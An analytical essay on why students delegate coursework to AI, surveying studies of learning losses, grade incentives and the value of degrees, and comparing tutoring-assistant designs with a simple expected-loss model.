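If students use AI only because others do, we would expect many of them to want a ban. News reports in November 2026, such as Hale's *Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked* (2026), said that many students would ban it if they could. In *Gen Z Wants to Quit AI, But Can't* (2026), published the same month by the social media company Fizz, 55.7% of American college students said they would permanently ban AI tomorrow.

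That figure overstates the evidence for pressure because it includes students who never use AI, and so aren't giving in to pressure to use it. The relevant students are those who use AI and still want a ban. Among students who used it several times a day, only one in five wanted one. Fizz also asked about AI in general, and 35.4% of the students who wanted a ban cited environmental damage and data centres. Some of them might not object to AI in coursework if it used less electricity.

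The survey had other weaknesses. It received 9,727 answers to its first question, but only 5,282 students finished, and those who cared most about AI may have been more likely to continue. Students could also say they would ban AI without giving anything up. Even so, if a fifth of the heaviest users would really prefer a world without AI, a teacher can't assume that a student who uses it every day is glad to have it.

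The remedy for pressure is a rule that binds everyone, and no single assistant can supply one. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes how a physics teacher tried, by building a tutor for a class of about fifteen. The tutor asked questions instead of giving answers. It was excellent for students willing to engage with it but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". The teacher now also assesses students in one-to-one conversations about their work, and students can't hand those conversations over to an AI.

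The students in Fu and colleagues' study reached a similar conclusion. They thought blanket bans were impractical and would lead students to hide their AI use, and they recommended more in-person quizzes and exams. A supervised exam applies to the whole class at once, so nobody falls behind by preparing for it honestly. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that schools could adopt structured AI tools together. That might help during lessons, but students could still use other AI tools at home.

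### Students who know the cost

A student who wants to learn can still prefer to spend the evening on something else. The film student, for example, might know that taking tonight's solutions won't help her learn any statistics, but take them anyway because she would rather work on her rough cut.

One student in Kapoor and colleagues' study seems to have made this kind of decision. The student understood what the first two tasks required and did them without the button, but pressed it for the third to avoid spending too long on one unfamiliar step. A student in Fu and colleagues' interviews described being led to "trade my learning for a good grade". That student knew about the trade but blamed a culture that puts grades first, so the decision could have been a choice, a response to pressure, or both.

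If taking the answer is a choice, concern for the student gives an assistant no reason to refuse. But an assistant shouldn't treat a request as a considered choice merely because nobody has shown otherwise. Few students know exactly how much they lose by delegating, and a company that profits from delegation has little reason to find out for them.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could look for regret, but they would have to distinguish it from shame. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) describes shame and guilt about using AI among computing students, some of whom shamed their instructor for using it. A student can feel ashamed because classmates disapprove, without wishing he had done the work. It would be better to ask the nurse what he would do if he had the same evening again, with the same deadline and classmates.

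| What researchers could observe | Mistake | Lapse | Pressure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would he act differently if he had the evening again? | Yes, once he sees what he failed to learn | Yes | No, unless his classmates did too | No |
| Does he want a limit on his own use? | Not until he learns the cost | Yes | No | No |
| Does he want a limit on everyone's use? | Not until he learns the cost | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
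| What does he do after accurate feedback on his learning? | Changes how he studies | Resolves to change, and often fails | Carries on | Carries on |

Wanting a limit on everyone doesn't prove that a student is under pressure. The film student might support a rule against delegation and still hope to break it herself. A student who lapses might support one because it would remove the temptation. The explanations can also combine, as when the nurse resolves to do his own work but gives in on the night he hears that half the class has already used ChatGPT to finish theirs.

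Researchers could use Bursztyn and colleagues' method with students to help distinguish mistakes, lapses, pressure and choice. They could first give students accurate feedback on what they learn with and without AI, which should remove most of the mistakes. Then they could ask each student how much money they would need to give up AI for a term, first if only they gave it up and then if the whole class did. A student who would give it up alone for nothing, or even pay to have it blocked, probably expects to lapse. One who would demand money to give it up alone but would gladly give it up with the class is probably under pressure. A student who would want money in both cases can reasonably be said to have chosen to use it.

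## Whether a grade without learning is worth having

The trainee nurse wants to learn statistics, and the film student only wants to pass it. An evening of honest work would serve both if nobody could pass without learning the method, or if a pass without the learning turned out to be worthless later. Even a student who cared only about the grade would then have to learn, so it would matter much less which goal was deeper. Whether this is the case depends on whether grades require learning and whether employers pay for learning.

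### Higher homework marks, lower exam marks

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. As Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, describes it, the students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which went like this:

1. A teacher explained a topic and solved examples on the board.
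2. Students worked through practice problems. One group had only textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which gave step-by-step hints and withheld the answers.
3. Everyone took an unaided exam on problems of the same kind.

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the textbook group on the exam. Most GPT Base users simply asked for the answer, although its answers were right only about half the time.

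According to Dolan, both the practice and the exam counted towards students' class grades, so whether copying answers helped a student's grade depended on how much each part counted. Assuming that students without AI average the same mark in both parts, a 48% gain in the practice and a 17% loss in the exam would cancel out if the exam carried about 74% of the grade. If it carried less, a student who cared only about her grade would do better by copying, even if she knew that it would hurt her in the exam.

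GPT Tutor's users probably did so well in the practice sessions because the researchers had given it the correct solutions. So in 2023, a student who wanted marks would have been better off with the hints. Current chatbots make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so this advantage has probably gone.

The Turkish students used AI for only a few hours. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. Those who used AI chose their own tools and used them as they liked. The researchers compared how these students' marks changed after they started using AI with how marks changed over the same months among students who never used it. The two groups had almost identical marks before the users started.

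| Outcome for students who used AI | Change |
|---|---|
| Homework scores, after six to ten months | up 18% |
| Time per homework assignment | down from 64 to 45 minutes |
| Monthly closed-book exams, after six to ten months | down 20% |
| High-school entrance exam, after two years or more | down 24% |
| College entrance exam, after two years or more | down 18% |

Nearly all the loss fell on students who finished their homework unusually fast. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less than 50 minutes per assignment, which was faster than any non-user. These fast users got high homework marks and very low exam marks, as you would expect if the AI was doing the homework. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got about the same exam marks as them. These slower users had only average marks before they took up AI, so ability doesn't seem to explain the difference,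 though some may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI.

This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment because students chose when to start using AI and reported the date themselves, sometimes years later. The losses are also surprisingly large. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take a student from the middle of the year group to roughly the bottom tenth, yet the time saved on homework was only 5–6% of a student's weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues think students who outsourced their weekend homework probably outsourced other schoolwork too, and that students who skip practice may get less out of lessons. They did find that losses rose with use, from about 5% among students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week to about 30% among those who reported five hours or more.

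The small gain that Contractor and Reyes found a week after their experiment doesn't contradict this, because their students had little incentive to finish early.

### Why an exam may not be enough

In China, the college entrance exam alone decides who gets into college, so even a student who only wants a college place has to learn. Yet most of the AI users seem to have outsourced their homework, which lowered their entrance exam scores and so worked against them even if they only wanted the grade.

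Some students may not have noticed that they were learning less. Their exam scores slipped over about six months, while their homework scores went up. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with the highest scores tended to do worst in exams, so a parent who checked the homework would have been reassured. In the Turkish experiment, students with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that even high achievers were too optimistic.

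Students seem to respond when the exam is close or the harm becomes clearer. Those in the two year groups about to take an entrance exam were less likely to have started using AI. The loss after five months of use also shrank, from around 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues found the same decline when they followed a single group of early users, so students or teachers had probably adapted.

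Means paternalism is easier to justify for these students than for the film student, because copying makes them less likely to get the college place they want. But this argument depends on the entrance exam, and many university courses have no similar exam.

### Courses that students can pass without understanding

Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) is based on focus groups and a survey of 1,055 students at 52 UK universities and colleges. It includes these findings:

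- 47% worried that their grades didn't fully reflect what they knew.
- 38% said they sometimes submitted work they couldn't fully explain without going back to their sources.
- 33% agreed that they could get good grades without deeply understanding the material.
- 21% felt that their course mainly rewarded thinking and reasoning.

The first two figures are easy to misread. A student whose grades don't reflect what she knows may think they are too low. 42% of respondents both called themselves very confident learners and said their grades didn't match their knowledge. Many people who learn a lot from writing an essay would still need to check their sources before explaining all of it. The 33% is better evidence that grades and learning can diverge, although two thirds of students didn't agree.

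The focus groups show how students respond when they can get a good grade without learning. A postgraduate finance student with an average of 80% said that in subjects he disliked, "my main goal is to just get a good grade". In those subjects he used AI as much as possible and only checked its output for errors and bias that might lose him marks. In modules he cared about, he used it only for brainstorming. His marks evidently didn't suffer, so his course gave him no reason to work differently.

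A business student quoted in Wonkhe's additional analysis sounds a lot like the film student. The student was taking a compulsory statistics module, didn't use statistics in any other module and said, "I'm never going to need to know this." They let the AI do the working and reformatted it to look like their own.

In a third, more troubling story, a postgraduate described a hard-working international student who had avoided AI and received a lower second, the third-highest class of degree result. The student then felt forced to use AI and began getting good grades, but couldn't say with much certainty that they had learned anything. The student seems to have wanted to learn, but to have given that up because the good marks went to people who used AI.

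### What changes when students expect to explain their work

Two students in the same focus group had both used AI on assessed work. One, who was taking a maths module, said she needed to do the assignment herself rather than rely on AI because she had to sit an exam on the module in a few months. The other was taking a computing module assessed entirely by coursework. She had let AI structure her whole assignment while she worked "on autopilot", and she still didn't get a good mark.

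Dickinson and Marshall (2026), who previewed the research for Wonkhe, overstate the case when they call the exam the single difference between the students. The students also differed as people and in what they studied, and the computing student may have disliked the module anyway. A biomedical student gives better evidence because she compares her own behaviour on different courses. If there is an exam, she has the AI explain the material, argues with it, and gets it to quiz her until she can manage alone, but if there is only coursework, she just wants help finishing it. So she can use the same chatbot to learn or to avoid learning, depending on how she will be assessed.

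The survey can't show how often exams have this effect, because it didn't change how anyone assessed the students. Students who believed that their course mainly rewarded outputs used AI about twice as much as those who felt it valued thinking. Perhaps such courses push students towards AI, but students who rely on AI may also come to believe that understanding is unnecessary. Wonkhe recruited respondents through students' unions that subscribe to its services, and filled the focus groups with student representatives, who are probably more engaged than most. Those unions would presumably welcome the report's conclusion that the fault lies with assessment rather than with students, though it may still be right.

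### What grade inflation does

When high grades become common, students can get them with less learning. Harvard's Office of Undergraduate Education reported in October 2025 that about 60% of undergraduate grades there were As, up from about a quarter twenty years earlier. Better students or better teaching could explain some of the rise, but the office concluded that grades were no longer serving their purpose.

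In February 2026, a Harvard faculty committee proposed limiting As to 20% of each class plus four, so a seminar of ten could have six As and a lecture course of 200 could have 44. Employers might take more notice of a scarcer A, but scarcity alone doesn't make it evidence of learning. If grades in the lecture course depended on essays written at home, students who did their own work would be competing for the 44 As against students who used AI. The limit could increase the pressure on everyone to have AI do their work. It would reward learning only if the As went to students who had shown what they could do without AI.

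### Whether employers pay for what graduates learn

A grade without learning might not do a student much good. The best evidence that learning matters to employers comes from Colombia. In 2006, the Universidad de los Andes, the country's top university, cut the coursework for its economics degree by 20% and for its business degree by 14%. The degrees kept their names, and the university still admitted students to them by their scores in a national exam.

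Arteaga (2018), in *The effect of human capital on earnings*, compared the wages of Los Andes graduates before and after the university cut its required coursework, using graduates of other leading Colombian universities as a comparison group. Wages fell by about 16% in economics and 13% in business. The size of the entering class, its exam scores and the graduation rate hadn't changed, so graduates were as able as before but had studied less. If a degree were only a signal of ability, their pay should have stayed the same.

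Employers seem to have noticed the missing knowledge. Many top employers told Arteaga (2016), for an earlier draft of the paper, that they had detected the change through tests they gave applicants. At Colombia's central bank, a Los Andes economist's chance of being hired fell by 17 percentage points.

A 16% fall in pay, spread evenly over the 12 courses that economics students no longer had to take, comes to a little over 1% per course. Some courses must have mattered much more than others. The same reform made both Monetary Policy and Marxist Economics optional, and the loss of Monetary Policy presumably mattered more to the central bank. The courses were also in economics, and most of the students wanted jobs in economics, so the reform is weak evidence of what a film editor loses by not knowing statistics.

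The Los Andes graduates also differ from students who delegate in that they had visibly taken fewer courses. The finance student has every module on his transcript, with good marks. An employer that tests applicants would discover that he hadn't learned the material. One that reads only the transcript would pay him as if he had, at least until his work showed otherwise. How much he loses depends on whether the job needs the subject and how soon anyone checks.

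In an article for ProMarket, Arteaga wrote that the size of the fall suggests what students learn in class matters most. The published paper rejects only a theory in which signalling explains everything. This narrower claim is easier to defend because the reform removed less than a quarter of either degree, so it can't show what graduates would have earned if they had learned nothing.

### What the certificate is worth by itself

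Other economists have tried to measure the value of the certificate by comparing people who know about the same amount but differ in whether they have it.

Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, compared American students who barely passed the exams required for a high-school diploma with those who barely failed. Students who barely fail know almost as much as those who barely pass, so a large gap in their later earnings would have to come from the diploma. They found little sign of such a gap. In an earlier version covering Florida and Texas, Martorell and Clark (2010) could rule out an effect on earnings of more than 5% or 6%.

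This counts against the idea that employers pay for a diploma whatever its holder knows, but it may not apply to university degrees. An employer hiring school leavers can learn a lot from an interview or a week's trial, and may never check whether an applicant has a diploma. A law firm choosing among hundreds of graduates is more likely to look at their degrees. The film student also needs her degree for anything that requires one, such as a postgraduate course, whether or not it affects her pay.

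Studies of the GED, a certificate that American high-school dropouts can earn by passing a set of tests, have had mixed results. Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, used the fact that states set different pass marks, so people with the same scores could get the certificate in one state but not in another. They estimated that the certificate raised the earnings of young white dropouts by 10–19%, and attributed the gain to signalling because the certificate couldn't have taught them anything. They found no significant effect for dropouts from minority groups.

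Later work was less favourable to the certificate. Jepsen, Mueser and Troske, in *Labor-Market Returns to the GED Using Regression Discontinuity Analysis*, found no significant effect on women's earnings. Men's earnings rose only in the second year after the test, and the gain then disappeared. Heckman, Humphries and Mader (2010), in *The GED*, reviewed the literature and concluded that the certificate had minimal value in the labour market. So a certificate can sometimes raise earnings by itself, but the GED is weak evidence that it usually does.

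None of these studies measures what share of a degree's value comes from learning. The economist Nick Huntington-Klein argues in *Human capital versus signaling is empirically unresolvable* (2021) that none could. The research described here illustrates the difficulty. Most of the employers that Arteaga interviewed knew about the reform at Los Andes, so they may have thought less of the degree itself as well as of graduates' knowledge. The diploma study isolates the effect of the diploma itself, but employers may also treat years of schooling or hard courses as signals. And when the central bank tests an applicant on monetary policy, it may want someone who knows the subject or someone clever and patient enough to have learned it, and the same answers would get the applicant the job in either case.

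A student can decide what to do about one problem set without settling this question. The decision depends more on whether anyone will later rely on or test the skill it practices, which the average return to a degree can't show.

### Which students have to choose

Suppose the film student would get 60 for her problem sets and 60 in the exam if she did the work herself. If she delegated it, she would get 90 for the problem sets but 40 in the exam. The pass mark for the course is 50.

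| Exam's share of the marks | Overall mark if she does the work | Overall mark if she delegates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 90 |
| 50% | 60 | 65 |
| 70% | 60 | 55 |
| 90% | 60 | 45 |

A student who wanted the highest possible mark should do her own work once the exam carried more than 60% of the marks. The film student wants only to pass, so she could go on delegating until it carried more than 80%. Raising the exam's share to 70% would therefore change only the ambitious student's behaviour. A university would do better to require a pass in the exam itself, because the film student would then have to learn enough statistics to get 50, even if the exam carried only 20% of the marks.

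This would bring her goal closer to the nurse's, but only for the exam. Students in Wonkhe's focus groups complained that timed exams encourage people to cram and forget. If the film student can cram for hers in a weekend, she will, and she may remember very little by the summer, while the nurse needs to remember the method for years. Asking students to explain their work in person might test understanding better, but one mature student said that many classmates had found an interview-style assessment distressing, and that she was worse at explaining herself aloud than on paper. She could get a bad mark because she was nervous, even if she had learned the material.

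When coursework determines the whole grade, the film student's grade no longer depends on learning. She wants only the grade, so she isn't torn between learning and the grade, and any conflict is between her and the university. The night-shift student isn't torn either, because that student has already learned the method and would pass an unaided exam no matter how the problem sets got done.

Students have to choose between learning and a good grade only if they want both and their course rewards finished work more than understanding. The international student was in this position, and the nurse could be too if his course had no exam and a good placement depended on his marks. Learning the method would take up his evenings and earn him no extra marks, while classmates who delegated the work scored higher. If he took the solutions, his tutors might conclude that he cared only about the grade,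 even though their marking scheme had made him choose.

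## What an assistant can do when it does not know the student's goal

The trainee nurse, the film student and the night-shift student all send the same eight words, so an assistant can't tell from the message which of them is asking. Its developer has to decide in advance how it should respond, and there are five main designs.

| Design | What the student gets | Whose view of the goal it follows | Whom it fails |
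|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as asked | Solutions | The student's, as typed before a deadline | The nurse |
| Tutor by default, no exit | Hints, however often the student asks for solutions | The developer's | The film student and the night-shift student |
| Tutor by default, easy exit | Hints, and a button that gives solutions | The developer's, until the student overrules it | The nurse, on nights when he presses the button |
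| Ask first | A choice between solutions and working through the problems | The student's, as stated when asked | The nurse, if the deadline answers for him |
| Follow a setting made by the teacher or school | Hints or solutions, depending on the setting | The teacher's or school's | The film student and the night-shift student if the setting is hints, the nurse if it is solutions |

Students may still get around a tutor that doesn't let them skip its questions, because they can open another assistant. Estonia has run into this problem with AI Leap, a national programme that gives upper secondary students a tutor that asks questions. ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* quotes the programme's head, Ivo Visak, on the difficulty of competing with "a device in your pocket that answers everything".

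Developers can guess less about the right default by testing what the student knows. In a British classroom trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the learning platform Eedi offered some students a tutor only after they got the first question of a unit wrong. They could cancel the session at any time. The night-shift student would probably get that question right and never see the tutor, while the film student would see it and cancel.

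How well asking first works depends largely on the options the assistant offers. In *Towards SocratiCode* (2026), a small design study of a programming tutor for schoolchildren, one participant liked being asked whether they wanted a hint or to do the problem alone. But neither option provided the answer, so a student like the film student would have had no suitable choice.

Teachers know things that the assistant doesn't, such as whether the exam will test the method. But a single setting for the whole class applies to the nurse and the film student alike. Students might accept it more readily if they had helped to choose it. AI Leap and two youth organisations held discussions with 950 upper secondary students in 18 schools, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026). Jezierski's *Students expect clear rules for using AI* reports that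 the students' main request was to be able to make clear agreements about AI with their teachers. Even then, the majority could choose a setting that the film student doesn't want.

Teachers may also influence students without restricting the assistant. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on AI in schools, includes a survey of 5,000 European students aged 13 to 19 by the think tank ThinkYoung. Among students whose teachers gave no guidance on AI, 36% had it do their assignments, compared with 18% of those given guidance. Schools that give guidance may differ in other ways, so the guidance may not have caused the whole gap.

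### The cost of guessing wrong

A simple calculation helps to compare the designs. Let *p* be the chance that the student wants to be taught. *L* is the loss if such a student is handed the answer, and *W* is the loss if a student who wanted the answer is made to work. Asking costs *c*, for the interruption. Take the invented values *p* = 0.6, *L* = 4, *W* = 5 and *c* = 0.5. The average cost per request is then:

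- **Answering:** *p* × *L* = 0.6 × 4 = 2.4
- **Tutoring with no exit:** (1 − *p*) × *W* = 0.4 × 5 = 2.0
- **Asking:** *c* = 0.5, if everyone answers truthfully

Asking has by far the lowest expected loss of these options. But if the tutor has an exit button, a student who wants the answer only has to read one hint and press it. If that cuts *W* to 1, tutoring has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, less than asking does. A school's setting has an expected loss of 2.4 or 2.0, depending on which reply the school picks, unless the school knows more about its students than *p* reflects.

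Letting students correct a bad guess therefore helps much more than guessing well. Even the better of the two guesses has a loss of 2.0, while either way of letting the student decide has a loss of about 0.5 or less.

The ranking also changes with *p*. In the invented class of 100, students like the nurse sent 47% of the requests for solutions on the night of the deadline, but a tenth a week earlier.

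| Chance that the student wants to be taught | Answer | Tutor, no exit | Tutor, easy exit | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.47 (deadline night) | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 (a week before) | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Nearly everyone in this class who asks for solutions a week before the deadline really wants them, even though they still have time to work through hints, so answering at once is the best choice then. Tutoring with an easy way to opt out is better than asking students what they want, but only when *p* is above 0.5.

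### Students who say they just want the answer

The average loss from asking is only 0.5 if students say what they want. But suppose half of those who want to be taught are in a hurry and ask for solutions anyway. They each lose 4, so the average loss rises to 0.5 + (0.6 × 0.5 × 4) = 1.7. Tutoring with an exit button has the same weakness. If half of the students who want to be taught press the button, the average loss is 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6.

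If two thirds of them take the solutions, the loss is 2.1 for asking and 2.0 for the exit design, the same as for tutoring with no exit. There would then be a reasonable case for removing the button, but only if students stayed with the tutor without it.

Nobody knows how large this share is. In the programming course with a "See Solution" button, half the students pressed it at least once, but many only wanted to check their work. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a review of American studies, notes that students who manage their own learning well can use on-demand help to understand more, while others may click rapidly through hints to get the answer. So an exit button may work best for the students who were least likely to misuse it.

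Students can also change their minds partway through. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) describes students who engaged with an AI assistant's questions early in a conversation but challenged or redirected it more often later. An assistant that asked only at the start would miss this change, and one that kept asking would incur *c* each time.

Asking in September would be easier, because the student would answer once for the whole term, with no deadline near. The nurse would probably ask for hints. The assistant would still have to decide what to do in November, when he asked for an exception.

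### Who decides how much each mistake matters

Setting *L* at 4 and *W* at 5 means deciding that the film student's lost evening matters slightly more than the nurse's lost lesson. A statistics lecturer might instead set *L* at 8 and *W* at 2, which gives answering an expected loss of 4.8 and tutoring with no exit an expected loss of 0.8. A company that sells finished essays might set *L* at 0.5, which lowers the expected loss from answering to 0.3, less than that of asking or tutoring with an exit. Both the lecturer and the company could present their result as a neutral calculation of what is best for students.

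The lecturer might go further and argue that doing the work would benefit the film student, whatever she thinks. If that benefit is 1, *W* is −1 and tutoring with no exit has an average loss of −0.4, which makes it the best design. An exit button would only let her avoid something good for her. This argument is ends paternalism, which is easy to overlook because it enters the calculation as the value of *W*.

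Comparing average losses also requires a judgement about how to weigh one student's loss against another's. With the original numbers, tutoring with no exit has a lower average loss (2.0) than answering (2.4). But the film student, who never agreed to this, loses 5 so that the nurse can avoid losing 4. The night-shift student might lose more than either of them, since work starts at ten whether or not the problem set is finished. Using one *W* for both students assumes their evenings are worth the same.

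A developer could ask students how much each mistake would bother them. That would be fairer than guessing, but students who can answer can usually also say whether they want the solution.

### Getting the answer first and studying later

The calculation treats wanting the answer and wanting to be taught as alternatives, but the nurse may want the answer tonight and the teaching on Saturday. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (Feng, Tian and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar pattern among Chinese junior-high students preparing for the Zhongkao, the high-school entrance exam. The researchers interviewed four students and a teacher before designing a mathematics tutor. Students who were short of time resisted long sequences of questions that they couldn't skip. They still wanted to learn, but they wanted to decide when a problem was worth the time to study deeply. One student, called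 Chloe in the paper, wanted to get through problems she already knew how to do as fast as possible, much as the night-shift student does.

The researchers then built a tutor that presents each solution in layers. A student photographs a problem and sees a short summary of the main idea, with sections that expand into step-by-step explanations. The final answer is easy to find. The student can also ask about a confusing step, try a similar problem or save the problem for later.

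Twelve students used it for 12 days. One student, Lilly, had set up a problem about a function graph correctly but made an arithmetic error. Looking at the final answer first helped her find it.

However, the students rarely took up the optional teaching at the time. They opened the panel for follow-up questions 14 of the 140 times they viewed a solution, and opened 8 of the 93 practice cards they were shown. Lilly said she could barely finish her homework, so she had no time for similar problems. Students did save difficult problems for later review, which may mean they wanted to study them at a better time. But saving a problem is weak evidence of this, since people also save articles they never read.

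In the calculation, layers reduce *L*, because a student who wants to be taught gets some teaching along with the answer. If *L* fell from 4 to 0.5, the expected loss from answering would be only 0.3, lower than for any other design. Whether *L* falls that far depends on how much students learn from reading the steps. Feng and colleagues can't say how much they learn, because the study relied on logs, observations and interviews. Only 84 of 149 attempts to get a solution from the app succeeded, so some students may also have lost patience with it before they reached the teaching.

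### Ten minutes alone with the textbook

A developer who knows that a student wants to learn still has to decide how much freedom to give. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a restriction that many teachers would find sensible. At a laboratory in Berlin, 334 university students spent 25 minutes studying part of an economics textbook for an unaided test. Chance decided which of three groups each student joined:

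- **Textbook only:** students read without any AI.
- **Unrestricted:** students had an AI tutor beside the text from the start.
- **Restricted:** students read alone for ten minutes before the tutor became available.

The tutor answered questions freely in both AI groups, so "restricted" refers only to the wait. The researchers expected the wait to help because students might otherwise turn to the tutor before they understood enough to ask good questions.

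Unrestricted students scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the textbook group. Restricted students scored 0.13 higher, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant (p-value 0.066). So the experiment does not support the wait, and suggests it may do harm.

Students with free access to the tutor still read the book. They read for 5.7 minutes on average before asking anything, then asked more as they went on. Restricted students sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor appeared, perhaps because they had been storing them up.

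The students would probably have chosen the restriction. When the researchers asked how long someone should read before using the tutor, the textbook group's average answer was about 17 minutes and the AI groups' was about 15.5. Restricted students also enjoyed preparing for the test more than the textbook group did and were somewhat overconfident about their scores. Fischer and colleagues warn that paternalistic limits that copy students' mistaken beliefs may make tutors less effective.

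A student can usually say whether she wants to learn economics, but she may be a poor judge of how long to read alone. An assistant could therefore first ask about her goal, then use evidence to choose a method, as long as she could change the method if it didn't suit her.

The experiment doesn't apply to the film student's case, because its participants had no coursework to hand in and couldn't finish early. They earned €0.25 for each correct test answer, so even those with no interest in economics had a reason to learn. The benefits also seemed to go mainly to students who said they weren't prone to procrastinate, though the groups were so small that this is only weak evidence.

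### Letting instructors choose

The largest test of tutoring designed by teachers is the trial by Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. It covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis, and ran as follows:

1. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, with technical help from the researchers. They made practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, simulations and guides to the course material.
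2. The researchers grouped similar classes and randomly chose which would use their tools immediately and which would wait a term.
3. They compared each class's results with those from earlier years, using unaided exams, typically on paper and under supervision.

Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 in the analysis of whole classes. Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got the answer. But the tools differed in many other ways, and the trial was too small to show which features helped. The trial is therefore better evidence for letting instructors design the tools than for any particular rule about withholding answers.

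Instructors couldn't always get the tools to follow their rules. One changed the instructions several times, but the AI kept answering the discussion questions. Students also used the tools unevenly. Another instructor said some students used the tool a lot and the rest used it once, and a third saw use rise as deadlines approached.

These gains are good evidence that the tools taught students something, but not that students wanted to be taught. Suppose a tutor that students can't opt out of raises both the nurse's and the film student's exam marks by 8. A class of students like either one would gain 8 on average, so the average wouldn't show whether students welcomed the hints or resented them.

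Better scores help to estimate *L*, because they show how much a student like the nurse stands to lose if he only gets answers, but they leave *p* unknown. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* reports that OpenAI told governments that usage and satisfaction aren't evidence of learning. Students can also learn from a tutor without being satisfied with it, so a school that buys one needs to check both learning and satisfaction.

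The trial measured satisfaction using students' ratings of the course or the instructor, and found no detectable change. The estimate was a fall of 0.11 standard deviations, but anything from a fall of 0.31 to a rise of 0.10 was plausible. An average near zero could mean that few students cared either way, or that annoyance among students like the film student cancelled out gratitude among students like the nurse.

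An anonymous survey of the classes with AI tools was much more favourable. Sixteen times as many students said the tools had improved the course as said they had made it worse. But only 41% of students replied, and those who had used a tool just once had less reason to reply. One student praised the tool for not giving homework answers right away. But many of the tools had other features students liked, such as endless practice questions, so a student could like the tools and still wish they would solve the problem set.

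### Whether students choose study modes

Study modes should provide better evidence of what students want, because students can choose between guidance and answers. Common Sense Media's *Parents' Ultimate Guide to ChatGPT Study Mode* points out that students have to turn the mode on and that ordinary ChatGPT remains available. No AI company seems to have published how many students turn on a study mode, how many keep it on the night before a deadline, or how many leave it in the middle of a problem.

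When OpenAI launched study mode in 2025, Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning* reported that the company aimed to publish usage data in the coming months. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) instead described a trial with more than 300 college students. Students assigned to study mode scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than those who used ordinary search and video sites, but did not clearly do better in neuroscience. OpenAI said that some students used the mode more than others, but gave no figures.

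A later report, OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026), counted more than 460 million American messages about schoolwork in the busiest weeks. It didn't include the share that used study mode, and OpenAI said the analysis couldn't yet establish how often students were practising productively or looking for quick answers.

Even published figures would need careful interpretation, as data from a smaller system show. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes an assistant for computer science courses with general, homework and practice modes. Homework mode accounted for 53.8% of conversations, but this may not mean that students like being guided, because the software detected homework questions in the other modes and prompted students to switch. Students used practice mode least, and the software never directed them to it.

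Estonia's tutor has had a poor reception so far. It averaged 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction across 182 ratings, and the share of people who would warmly recommend it was 27.5 percentage points lower than the share who wouldn't. The ratings could reflect technical faults as easily as a dislike of being questioned, and 182 is a small sample for a programme that Apolitical's *AI Leap* says covers roughly 20,000 students. Teachers and students decide how much to use the app, so figures on who keeps using it could be more informative than the ratings.

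OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train the mode's behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked best. If it does, students who never asked for hints may start getting them by default. The number who receive hints would then be a poor measure of what students want, and OpenAI would need to report how many ask for the answer instead and how easily they get it.
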